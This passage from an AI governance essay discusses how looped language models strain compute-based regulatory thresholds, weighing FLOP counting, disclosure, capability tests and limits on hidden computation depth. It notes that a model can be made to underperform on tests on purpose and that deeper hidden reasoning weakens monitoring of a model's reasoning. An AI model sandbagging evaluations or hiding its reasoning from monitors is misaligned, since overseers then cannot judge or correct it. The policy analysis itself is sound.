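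Parameter count gives only the minimum memory needed to run a model. The key-value cache takes additional memory, and in a standard looped model it grows with every loop. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Ma, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters that shares this cache between loops, making it three times smaller. The model matched the average benchmark score of one trained with a fixed loop count and a full cache. If such methods spread, the weights will account for a larger share of a looped model's memory, and parameter count will be a better guide to who can run it.

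Parameter count doesn't show how much compute a thief or a user would need to run a model. Ord argues that stolen and open weights are less valuable when they take a lot of compute to run, because whoever runs them has to pay for it. A looped model is easier to copy but more expensive to run. The 123-billion-parameter model costs about twice as much per token as a conventional model with the same loss. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that malicious users may turn to open-weight models because extra compute narrows the gap with closed ones. Both can be right, since the cost would discourage someone who wants to serve millions of people more than someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

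### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to count operations and ignore parameters. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware records because they include every operation, whatever the architecture. Hooker and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* calls for a clearer definition of FLOP, which would stop developers from choosing a convenient formula. Most thresholds in force already use operations, so the main gap is in the instructions for counting them. Even a perfect count of training operations would leave out loops that users add later.

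Some proposals for international agreements would also limit post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. If converting GLM-5.4 added 10% to its base model's pretraining compute, the conversion took about 7×10²³ FLOP. That would exceed the post-training limit if the conversion counts as post-training. Titus's adapter would stay under that limit. Two other proposals would ban computing clusters faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and those limits don't depend on how a model uses its weights.

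Disclosure would help outsiders most. Erben and colleagues want developers to provide a formula for the compute of each training phase. For a looped model, that formula would have to include the loop count. They don't ask for the range of loop counts the model supports in use, or its FLOP per token at each end of that range. Anyone could calculate the compute-equivalent size from those figures, and a developer could publish them without revealing its training data. The figures would be out of date as soon as someone added loops to an open-weight model.

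Ord suggests keeping the high threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of compute when they are used. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Regulators could also apply the lower threshold to models with adjustable loop counts. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that change with the models released each year, and combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index.

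Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than training compute does. Heim and Koessler recommend them as a second step after the compute filter and say testers should use fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out a model's full abilities. For a looped model, that means testing at the loop count that gives the best results, and for an open-weight model it should also mean trying to add loops. But nobody can run these tests before training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose.

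Rules based on the developer's size avoid the counting problem. California already reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Adding a loop to a model doesn't change its developer's revenue, but a small company that converts a powerful open-weight model into a looped one would escape those duties. Erben and colleagues found that a threshold based on training cost is workable, but that cost is harder to measure than compute because people disagree about whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

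A limit on the depth of computation between visible tokens would address monitoring rather than capability. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that Astra's depth by this measure is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he didn't propose a legal limit. Vegesna and Dahal want developers to increase depth and visible reasoning together, at least until researchers can reliably translate hidden reasoning into words.

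Such a limit would be hard to define. Raschka describes a design from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, that feeds the final internal state for one token into the computation for the next. Each token passes through an ordinary number of layers, but the chain of hidden computation grows with every token. A limit on layers per token would miss this growth, so the limit would have to apply to the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through visible text. It also wouldn't address reasoning that becomes harder to monitor for other reasons. According to Raschka, OpenAI's documentation for Astra links the decline in monitorability mostly to shorter and less informative reasoning text.
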